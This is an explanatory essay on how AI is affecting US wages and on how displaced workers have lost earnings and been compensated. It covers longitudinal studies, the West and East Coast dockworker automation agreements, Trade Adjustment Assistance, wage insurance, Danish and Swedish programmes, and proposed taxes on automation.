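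Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) used data on what people do with Claude to identify work exposed to AI in 321 American occupations. After 2023, real wages grew about 6.7% more slowly in occupations where people were using AI than in others, with no measurable loss of jobs, according to EmEx, a newsletter for human-resources managers. Apollo, an investment firm, estimated the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Its economist Torsten Slok took this as a sign that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, without cutting staff, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026).

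Other researchers have found the opposite. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared American occupations and found that, after ChatGPT appeared, earnings rose in those highly exposed to AI. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. Since the autumn of 2022, average weekly pay had risen by 7.5% nationally, 8.5% in the most exposed tenth of industries and 16.7% in computer systems design, before allowing for inflation.

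Average pay can rise simply because fewer low-paid people are left in the job, as with accounting clerks after 1980. In computer systems design, employment has lagged behind the rest of the economy and young people have found it much harder to get in, so the 16.7% rise in average pay probably overstates what individual workers gained.

This distortion should make Apollo's estimate too small, if anything. But as with the other comparisons, pay in exposed occupations may have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology. The payroll data on people who stayed in their jobs avoid the distortion and show modestly slower pay growth in exposed work. On the evidence up to mid-2026, AI may have slightly slowed pay growth for some exposed workers, but it has not raised pay across the board.

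Workers with AI skills have been in demand. Employers pay 62% more for jobs that ask for AI skills by name, according to a 2026 report by the consultancy PwC that EmEx cites. This compares different jobs, and the people who get the ones asking for AI skills might have earned more than average anyway.

### Profits and the labour share

If AI saves time but workers' pay has hardly moved, the gains must be going to customers or owners, or be smaller than people think. A survey of French firms provides some evidence that they are smaller. In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees. Two-thirds were using generative AI, mainly for support functions, and 31% of those had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

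Genre and Parpais report that the firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their prices. Without lower prices, the productivity effect would be weaker, because the gains from cutting costs would go first to profits, and new demand for labour would depend on how the owners spend them. Competition may still force prices down.

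Workers' share of US national income has been declining since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of the fall in industries' labour shares to older kinds of automation, so it would be a mistake to blame any further decline on AI alone.

American workers were also in a weak position in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The quit rate was back to about its mid-2010s level and pay was no longer growing faster than prices, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). With few workers quitting for better offers, employers had less need to raise pay.

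Even by Apollo's estimate, AI appears to have moved little income from pay to profits so far. The $28 billion is under 0.1% of annual American output, which exceeds $30 trillion. Apollo calls its estimate a conservative minimum, but a loss five times as large would still lower the labour share by less than half a percentage point.

### What people expect

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The same year Daron Acemoglu published an estimate that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. AI has become much more capable since both forecasts were made.

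In France, 62% of people think that AI puts jobs at risk, according to a 2025 survey on digital technology that DG Trésor cites. The question was about jobs in general, so some of those who agreed may not have been worried about their own jobs.

Worry about AI can affect pay before AI has replaced anyone. JPMorgan counts software, publishing, graphic design and call centres among the most vulnerable fields. Phil Camporeale, an investment strategist at the bank, told Axios that workers in these fields were "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs" and were not asking for the wages they once did.

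Half of the 1,005 employed Americans surveyed by the company Software Finder in June 2026 said they were actively resisting new AI tools, Fortune reported. Fortune linked the resistance to fear of lower pay. The answers are self-reported, and "resisting" can mean anything from ignoring a chatbot to undermining a project.

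## What displaced workers lose and how they have been compensated

So far generative AI has mostly reduced hiring, and most people who already had jobs have kept them. Earlier layoffs show what those people could lose if they were laid off. Workers who lose a long-held job usually earn less for many years. In the United States, public programmes have replaced only a small part of these lost earnings.

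### The cost of losing a long-held job

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed 6,435 people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with one employer. They left between 1980 and 1986, and within a year their firms had shrunk to at least 30% below their peak size. Recession, foreign competition and new machines were all hurting Pennsylvania's industries at the time, so the study measures earnings losses after losing a long-held job, whatever the cause.

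The table compares workers who left in late 1981 with workers who kept their jobs. The figures are average yearly earnings in 1987 dollars.

| | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in late 1981 | $21,900 | $19,800 | −$2,100 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,700 | $27,800 | +$3,100 |
| Difference in growth | | | −$5,200 |

The workers who left earned $2,100 less than before and also missed the $3,100 rise that others received. Comparing only their own pay before and after the layoff would leave out more than half of the loss.

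Over all the years studied, workers' average loss five years after leaving was about a quarter of their 1979 earnings, and it had stopped shrinking by the third year. If the loss lasted until retirement at 65, the total would be worth about $80,000, or more than three years' pay. At most a quarter of that came from time spent looking for work, and the rest came from lower pay in later jobs.

| Group | Loss in the fifth year, as a share of 1979 earnings |
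|---|---|
| Steel and other primary metals | 40% |
| Shops and wholesalers | 29% |
| Finance, insurance and property | 3.5% |
| Factory workers whose new job was in the same industry | 17% |
| Factory workers whose new job was outside manufacturing | 38% |
| Workers who left in Pittsburgh in 1982, when jobs were scarce | 34% |
| Workers who left in Philadelphia in 1985, when jobs were plentiful | 19% |

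Part of the gap between steel and finance arises because pay fell for workers who kept their jobs in steel and rose for those who kept theirs in finance. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with people still in the same industry, those displaced from steel and from finance had both lost about 25%.

The study left out the quarter of leavers who never again had earnings recorded in Pennsylvania. Some had moved to other states, and others were probably out of work. Counting them all as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

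Workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s fared unusually badly. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% six years later. In both states the losses fell mostly on people who claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually large number of them.

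Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used nationwide Social Security records to study men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at the same firm. They added up each man's losses over twenty years, discounting future earnings by 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. Similarly, American farm workers who left the land in the Depression did far worse than those who left after World War II.

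Davis and von Wachter point out that American employers lay off millions of people every quarter, and that many of these workers, perhaps most, suffer little financial hardship. People who lose a job they have held for several years typically suffer large and lasting losses.

### Deaths after layoffs

Job loss also seems to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50–100% higher than expected. At that rate, a group that would normally have had 4 deaths per 1,000 men that year would have had 6 to 8. The increase shrank quickly but was still 10–15% twenty years later. If it lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The death rate rose little among men displaced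 close to retirement age.

Firms may lay off their least healthy workers, which would produce higher death rates among laid-off workers even if layoffs did no harm. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared the death rates of everyone who had worked at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with death rates at other firms. This comparison does not depend on whom firms chose to dismiss, and its results agreed with the main estimates.

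They calculate that lower average earnings could account for 50–75% of the long-run rise in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20–25%. These estimates rely on the general link between income and death rates, which may exist partly because illness reduces earnings. The data also did not show who lost health insurance, which American workers often get through their employer. Studies in Europe, where health care is usually public, have had mixed results. One in Sweden found extra deaths for four years after a workplace closed, while one in Finland found none.

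### Why pay stays low

A displaced worker's skills might be worth more to her old employer than to any other, because she learned that firm's products and machines. The old employer might have paid everyone well, perhaps because of a strong union. Or it might have underpaid her when she was young and promised more later, in which case she lost her job just as the higher pay was due.

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) measured some of these causes in Washington State, which records hours worked as well as pay. It studied long-serving workers who lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010. In the first year, almost all the lost earnings came from working fewer hours. After five years, these workers still earned 16% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, and about 70% of the gap came from lower hourly pay.

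They then divided each dollar of lost hourly pay into three parts:

- 57 cents came from losing a good match, meaning the extra pay that a particular worker earned at a particular firm.
- 17 cents came from moving to an employer that paid everyone less.
- 26 cents came from everything else, such as lost seniority or the stigma of a layoff.

About 70% of the workers moved to an employer whose general pay level was at least as high as the old one's, but they still took a substantial pay cut. The sample covers only people who kept working in Washington, so it leaves out those who stopped working.

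Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. They measured this change by how much more often online job advertisements in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. Earnings fell most for people who lost jobs in the occupations that had changed most. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, this result comes from people who switched occupations. For example, a bookkeeper who never learned the new software may take a job as a receptionist because other firms will not hire her as a bookkeeper.

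The 45% does not mean that technology caused 45% of layoffs. A bookkeeper whose employer went bankrupt for some other reason would have the same difficulty. Technology can therefore do workers no harm until they have to look for new jobs. This estimate also can't be added to those from Washington State, because part of the value of a good match between worker and employer may come from the employer still using the worker's old skills.

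### How the West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules

A strong union can bargain for compensation before machines arrive. By the late 1950s, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the Pacific coast of the United States had built up many rules that created work. These rules limited the weight of each load, set the number of men in a gang, and in some cases made longshoremen handle the same cargo more than once. Employers wanted to bring in forklift trucks and other machinery without these restrictions.

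The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers most of what they wanted, including the right to use labour-saving machines, change working methods and stop hiring unnecessary men. The association, which represented shipping lines and cargo-handling firms, accepted a minimum gang size for general cargo and a ban on "speed up", defined as an onerous workload for the individual worker.

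In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. About $2 million a year went toward guaranteed weekly pay, which men could claim if machines or new methods reduced their hours. The other $3 million a year paid for early retirement, lump sums and death benefits. The union called this money the men's share of the machine. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

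The pay guarantee did not cover hours lost because of a weak economy. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

Only men who were fully registered in 1960 were eligible for the fund's benefits. These "A" men had first call on work. The partly registered "B" men did much of the same work but could not claim from the fund, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They got only the ordinary benefits of the union contract, such as holiday pay and welfare. Men who registered later were also left out. The "A" men had therefore given up rules that would have protected future workers, in exchange for benefits that only the "A" men received.

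The employers paid for a wage guarantee that the longshoremen hardly used. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund held $13 million. The union voted to divide it among 10,000 full-time longshoremen as bonuses of $1,200 each, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront* on the local history site FoundSF. The next agreement dropped the guarantee and raised the lump sum at retirement to $13,000.

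Shipping containers then spread quickly, and longshoremen had no guarantee. Goods arrived at the port already packed, so longshoremen no longer moved them piece by piece. The labour needed to work a ship fell from about 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In 1971 some 15,000 longshoremen went on strike over who would pack the containers and how much work the union's members could count on. They closed the ports for 134 days in all, the country's longest dock strike up to then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974).

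The settlement restored the guarantee in a broader form. It promised class A workers 36 hours' pay a week and class B workers 18, though employers capped the total at $5.2 million a year. In 1973 employers also agreed to reduce the number of registered workers only as people retired or left. English bootmaking had also declined slowly, though no contract required it to.

Later deals kept the same principle. A 2002 contract gave retraining to about 400 clerks whose work was being computerised and guaranteed all unionised dockworkers a job until retirement, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. The guarantee still covers registered workers who cannot get a full week's work because of technology. Full-time registered workers now earn almost $233,000 a year on average, the employers' Pacific Maritime Association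 reports in *Unparalleled Wages & Benefits for West Coast Waterfront Workers*.

The dockworkers had advantages that few displaced workers share and that hand spinners and sharecroppers lacked entirely. They could close every port on the coast, cargo could not easily go elsewhere, and the machines saved employers enough to compensate the men and still profit.

### The East Coast dispute of 2024–25

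Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, who belong to a different union, opposed automation more strongly. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike from Maine to Texas, demanding higher pay and a ban on automation. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered to raise wages by about 62% over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks. Before those talks ended, Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union and said that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to American workers.

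The contract that eastern dockworkers ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated equipment. Employers can bring in partly automated cranes but must add jobs when they do. The eastern dockworkers kept much of their control over machines and won a large pay rise, whereas western dockworkers gave up control in 1960 in return for a share of the savings.

Shipping lines and their customers pay for the eastern deal through higher charges and forgone savings, and nobody yet knows how much it will have cost them by 2030, when the contract ends. Air Freight News (2023) argues that western ports gained a great deal from accepting mechanisation in the 1960s and that eastern ports lost out by resisting it. But trade with Asia was growing fast in those years and would have favoured the Pacific ports anyway.

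### Why ordinary unemployment benefits cover so little

Workers without such a contract rely on public programmes, and the most common one, unemployment insurance, pays only while someone is out of work. It did little for the Pennsylvania workers, because most of their losses came after they had found new jobs. Only a little over 40% of them received it in the first months. Dutch benefits are far more generous, but they still replaced only a small part of what workers lost when their employers automated.

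Paying benefits for longer can leave some displaced workers with little reason to hurry back to work, because their new jobs pay so much less than their old ones. Among the Pennsylvanians who drew benefits for 26 weeks or more, the typical payment was 45% of the old wage but 78% of the new one. For more than a third, benefits were higher than the pay they later accepted.

Retraining aims to raise displaced workers' pay in their new jobs, but making up their losses this way would take far more training than they have usually received. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that even with a return of 12% a year, which they considered high, it would take $50,000 of training per person to make up a yearly loss of $6,000. That would cover about two years of full-time study, including the wages the student gave up. Typical programmes lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars.

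Help with finding a job cost less and was better value. In an experiment in New Jersey, officials required randomly chosen unemployed people to attend a two-week workshop on looking for work. The workshop cost a few hundred dollars per person and raised earnings by about $450 over a later year. Referring people to training as well cost at least $2,300 more and had no clear additional effect. The gain from the workshop was far smaller than a loss of $6,000 a year.

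### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has offered more help to people who lose work to imports than to people who lose it to machines. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when it was cutting tariffs, to compensate workers harmed by the cuts. The eligibility rules were so strict that officials approved no claims until 1969. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, the programme paid for retraining and gave people an income while they studied once their unemployment benefits ran out.

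Many people who could have used Trade Adjustment Assistance never did. A group of workers, their union or their employer first had to ask the Labor Department to investigate whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Each worker then had to apply separately, and those who wanted the extra income usually had to enrol in training by a deadline. Workers who needed a wage at once could not wait for this process. This helps explain why disability payments grew so much more than this assistance in towns that competed with Chinese imports.

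Evaluations of the programme disagree. In 2012, the research company Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants were still earning less four years later. But people in training earn little while they study, and the participants often came from worse-hit places.

A 2018 study by the economist Benjamin Hyman got around the second problem by using the Labor Department's practice of assigning cases to investigators more or less at random. It compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with similar workers whose cases went to strict ones. Those who won approval earned about $50,000 more over ten years, partly because more of them were in work, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This is the stronger of the two studies because chance decided much of who got help. The results suggest that two years of serious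 training can temporarily make up a good part of a displaced worker's losses but does not restore the old career.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022, and Congress had not renewed it by 2025. Even before it lapsed, workers who lost their jobs because a domestic competitor adopted robots usually did not qualify.

### Wage insurance

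Because most of the loss comes from lower pay in later jobs, Jacobson and colleagues proposed in 1993 that the government make up part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. Congress later added this kind of payment, known as wage insurance, to Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers aged 50 or over. If the new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the program paid half of the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. A displaced clerk whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would receive $5,000 a year and reach the maximum after two years.

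Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the scheme by using Census Bureau earnings records to compare workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The economists concluded that the scheme paid for itself, since the government collected more tax and paid out less in unemployment benefits.

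This is good evidence for workers around 50, but it may not apply to 30-year-olds, who have more time to retrain and more to lose by taking the first job they find. In a Canadian experiment in the mid-1990s, offering similar payments raised full-time employment only slightly and briefly. Wage insurance also leaves half or more of the loss uncovered and ends after two years, while the losses in Pennsylvania showed no sign of ending.

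### Help for job changers in Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, so officials do not have to decide whether automation or imports caused the loss. Danish employers can dismiss people cheaply. In exchange, the state and the unemployment insurance funds pay low earners up to 90% of their previous pay for up to two years. Claimants must look for work or take courses.

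In an experiment in 2005 and 2006, Danish officials assigned about half of newly unemployed people in two areas to a more intensive programme of job-search courses and frequent meetings with a caseworker. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that the programme raised the rate at which people got jobs by about 30%. Some of the effect probably came from people who took a job to avoid the programme. The experiment measured how soon people found work, not how much they earned, so it cannot show whether long-serving workers recovered their old pay.

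Sweden's support starts earlier. Under agreements between unions and employers, firms pay a small share of their wage bill to job security councils, which start advising workers as soon as they get notice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced Swedes found work within a year, one of the highest rates among rich countries. The councils may explain part of this, but no study has compared the workers they helped with similar workers who went without them. Even with this support, the lowest-paid Swedes in shrinking occupations lost a larger share of their earnings than others did.

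In 2022 Sweden began to pay adults with a long work history up to 80% of their earnings, subject to a ceiling, while they study for up to 44 weeks. They do not have to lose a job first. The grant supports training on a scale closer to what the Pennsylvania figures suggest is needed than most earlier programmes did. So many people applied at first that the agency responsible struggled to process the claims.

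### The case for slowing automation down

A government could slow technological change so that fewer workers lose their jobs, instead of compensating them afterwards. The idea is at least as old as the 1780 proposal to tax spinning machines. The modern argument for it is that workers already in affected jobs need time to retire, retrain or move.

In a 2022 paper, Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo found that slowing the adoption of new technology with a temporary tax could raise total welfare, because sudden change does most of its harm in the early years, before workers have had time to adjust. The tax should start high and fall to zero as they adjust.

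Whether it is worth delaying a machine that replaces workers depends on how much money the machine saves. Suppose a firm spends $4 million a year on 100 clerks, who would together lose $1.2 million a year if a machine replaced them. If the machine does the work for 95% of the clerks' cost, it saves $200,000 a year, so a year's delay costs much less than the clerks would lose. If it does the work for 10% of their cost, it saves $3.6 million a year, so the delay costs three times what the clerks would lose. It would then be better to install the machine and compensate them. In both cases, delay helps the clerks only if they use the time to find other work, because otherwise they suffer the same loss a year later.

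Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a similar conclusion about robots, also in 2022. They assume that older workers in routine jobs can no longer change occupation, and that the tax office sees people's incomes but not what work they can do, so it cannot send money only to routine workers. A tax on robots helps these workers indirectly, because firms then buy fewer robots and pay routine workers more. But young people can choose another occupation, and a lasting tax would encourage too many of them to enter routine jobs. The best tax in their model therefore falls to zero once the older generation has retired.

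Taxing robots also reduces output somewhat. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used American data on robots and wages to estimate that the best rate is between 1% and 3.7%. A tax of that size would hardly change which machines firms buy or how much displaced workers earn. They also found that the best rate may fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises.

Taxing automation to slow it down also raises practical problems. An industrial robot is fairly easy to define, but nobody has a workable definition of software that replaces a person. Firms might move production abroad, as Ricardo feared in 1821. Taxes meant to be temporary often last, and if firms expect one to end soon, they may delay automating until it does. Slowing automation also does little for young people, because when an occupation declines gradually, firms keep their existing workers and hire fewer beginners.

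In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo made a more modest case, for taxing labour and machines at closer rates. They estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, so firms could profit from replacing a worker with a machine that was no cheaper before tax. Closer rates would discourage only such machines, and would not require anyone to define a robot.

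These papers use models to show what a well-designed tax could achieve. No country has taxed enough machines for long enough to show what such a tax does for displaced workers.

### Proposals made in 2026

Concern about AI has prompted new proposals, and the evidence for them varies widely. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that the effects on jobs will be uneven and calls for targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping ones. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for helping workers now, despite uncertainty about how many jobs AI will end.

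Before the recent boom, the Century Foundation, an American think tank, suggested extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to people who lose jobs to technology. This proposal has the most evidence behind it. The programme combines retraining, income support, wage insurance and help with moving, and Hyman's results suggest that the retraining and wage insurance both work, at least for several years. The main weakness is that eligibility would be hard to establish. For trade claims, investigators could look up imports of a product, but a firm that dismisses staff after buying AI software may have had several reasons. Opening the programme to everyone who loses a long-held job, as Denmark and Sweden do, would avoid this problem but cost more.

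Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that sharing the gains from AI would involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies. OpenAI proposed in 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on capital, such as higher rates on large capital gains, on corporate profits or on returns from AI. Both suggestions address how to raise the money but not which workers should receive it or how much.

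*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a scheme for compensating workers who lose out to AI. In the model, as AI improves, pay falls for people whose work it can do, such as translators and routine coders. Pay rises faster than national output for the engineers who build AI, and in line with output for people such as teachers and doctors. Because total output grows, a tax on the engineers could fund payments to those whose pay falls and leave everyone better off. This would go further than the compensation test, which requires only that such payments be possible.

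The tax rate on the engineers depends on the goal. If the aim is only to keep the translators as well off as they were before AI, the rate rises at first, as the translators' pay falls, and later declines, because the engineers are so rich by then that a smaller share of their income is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. If a single company controls AI, its early profits are too small for a profits tax to cover the translators' losses, so the engineers would still have to pay.

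Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't change how much people work, that everyone AI replaces finds another, lower-paid job, and that the government can identify the workers who have lost out. Real compensation schemes have run into problems on all three points, and nobody has tried theirs.

Most of the tested schemes would also miss the people generative AI seems to have hurt first. A graduate who has not found a first job has no layoff to report, no old wage for an insurer to top up, and too few years of work to qualify for a Swedish study grant. The best evidence on helping people into a first career comes from American programmes that choose a growing industry, screen applicants and train them for specific jobs in it. Randomised trials found that several of these programmes raised earnings substantially for years. But the trials enrolled mostly low-paid workers without degrees, and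 some of the programmes trained people for computer support jobs, which AI may also be changing.
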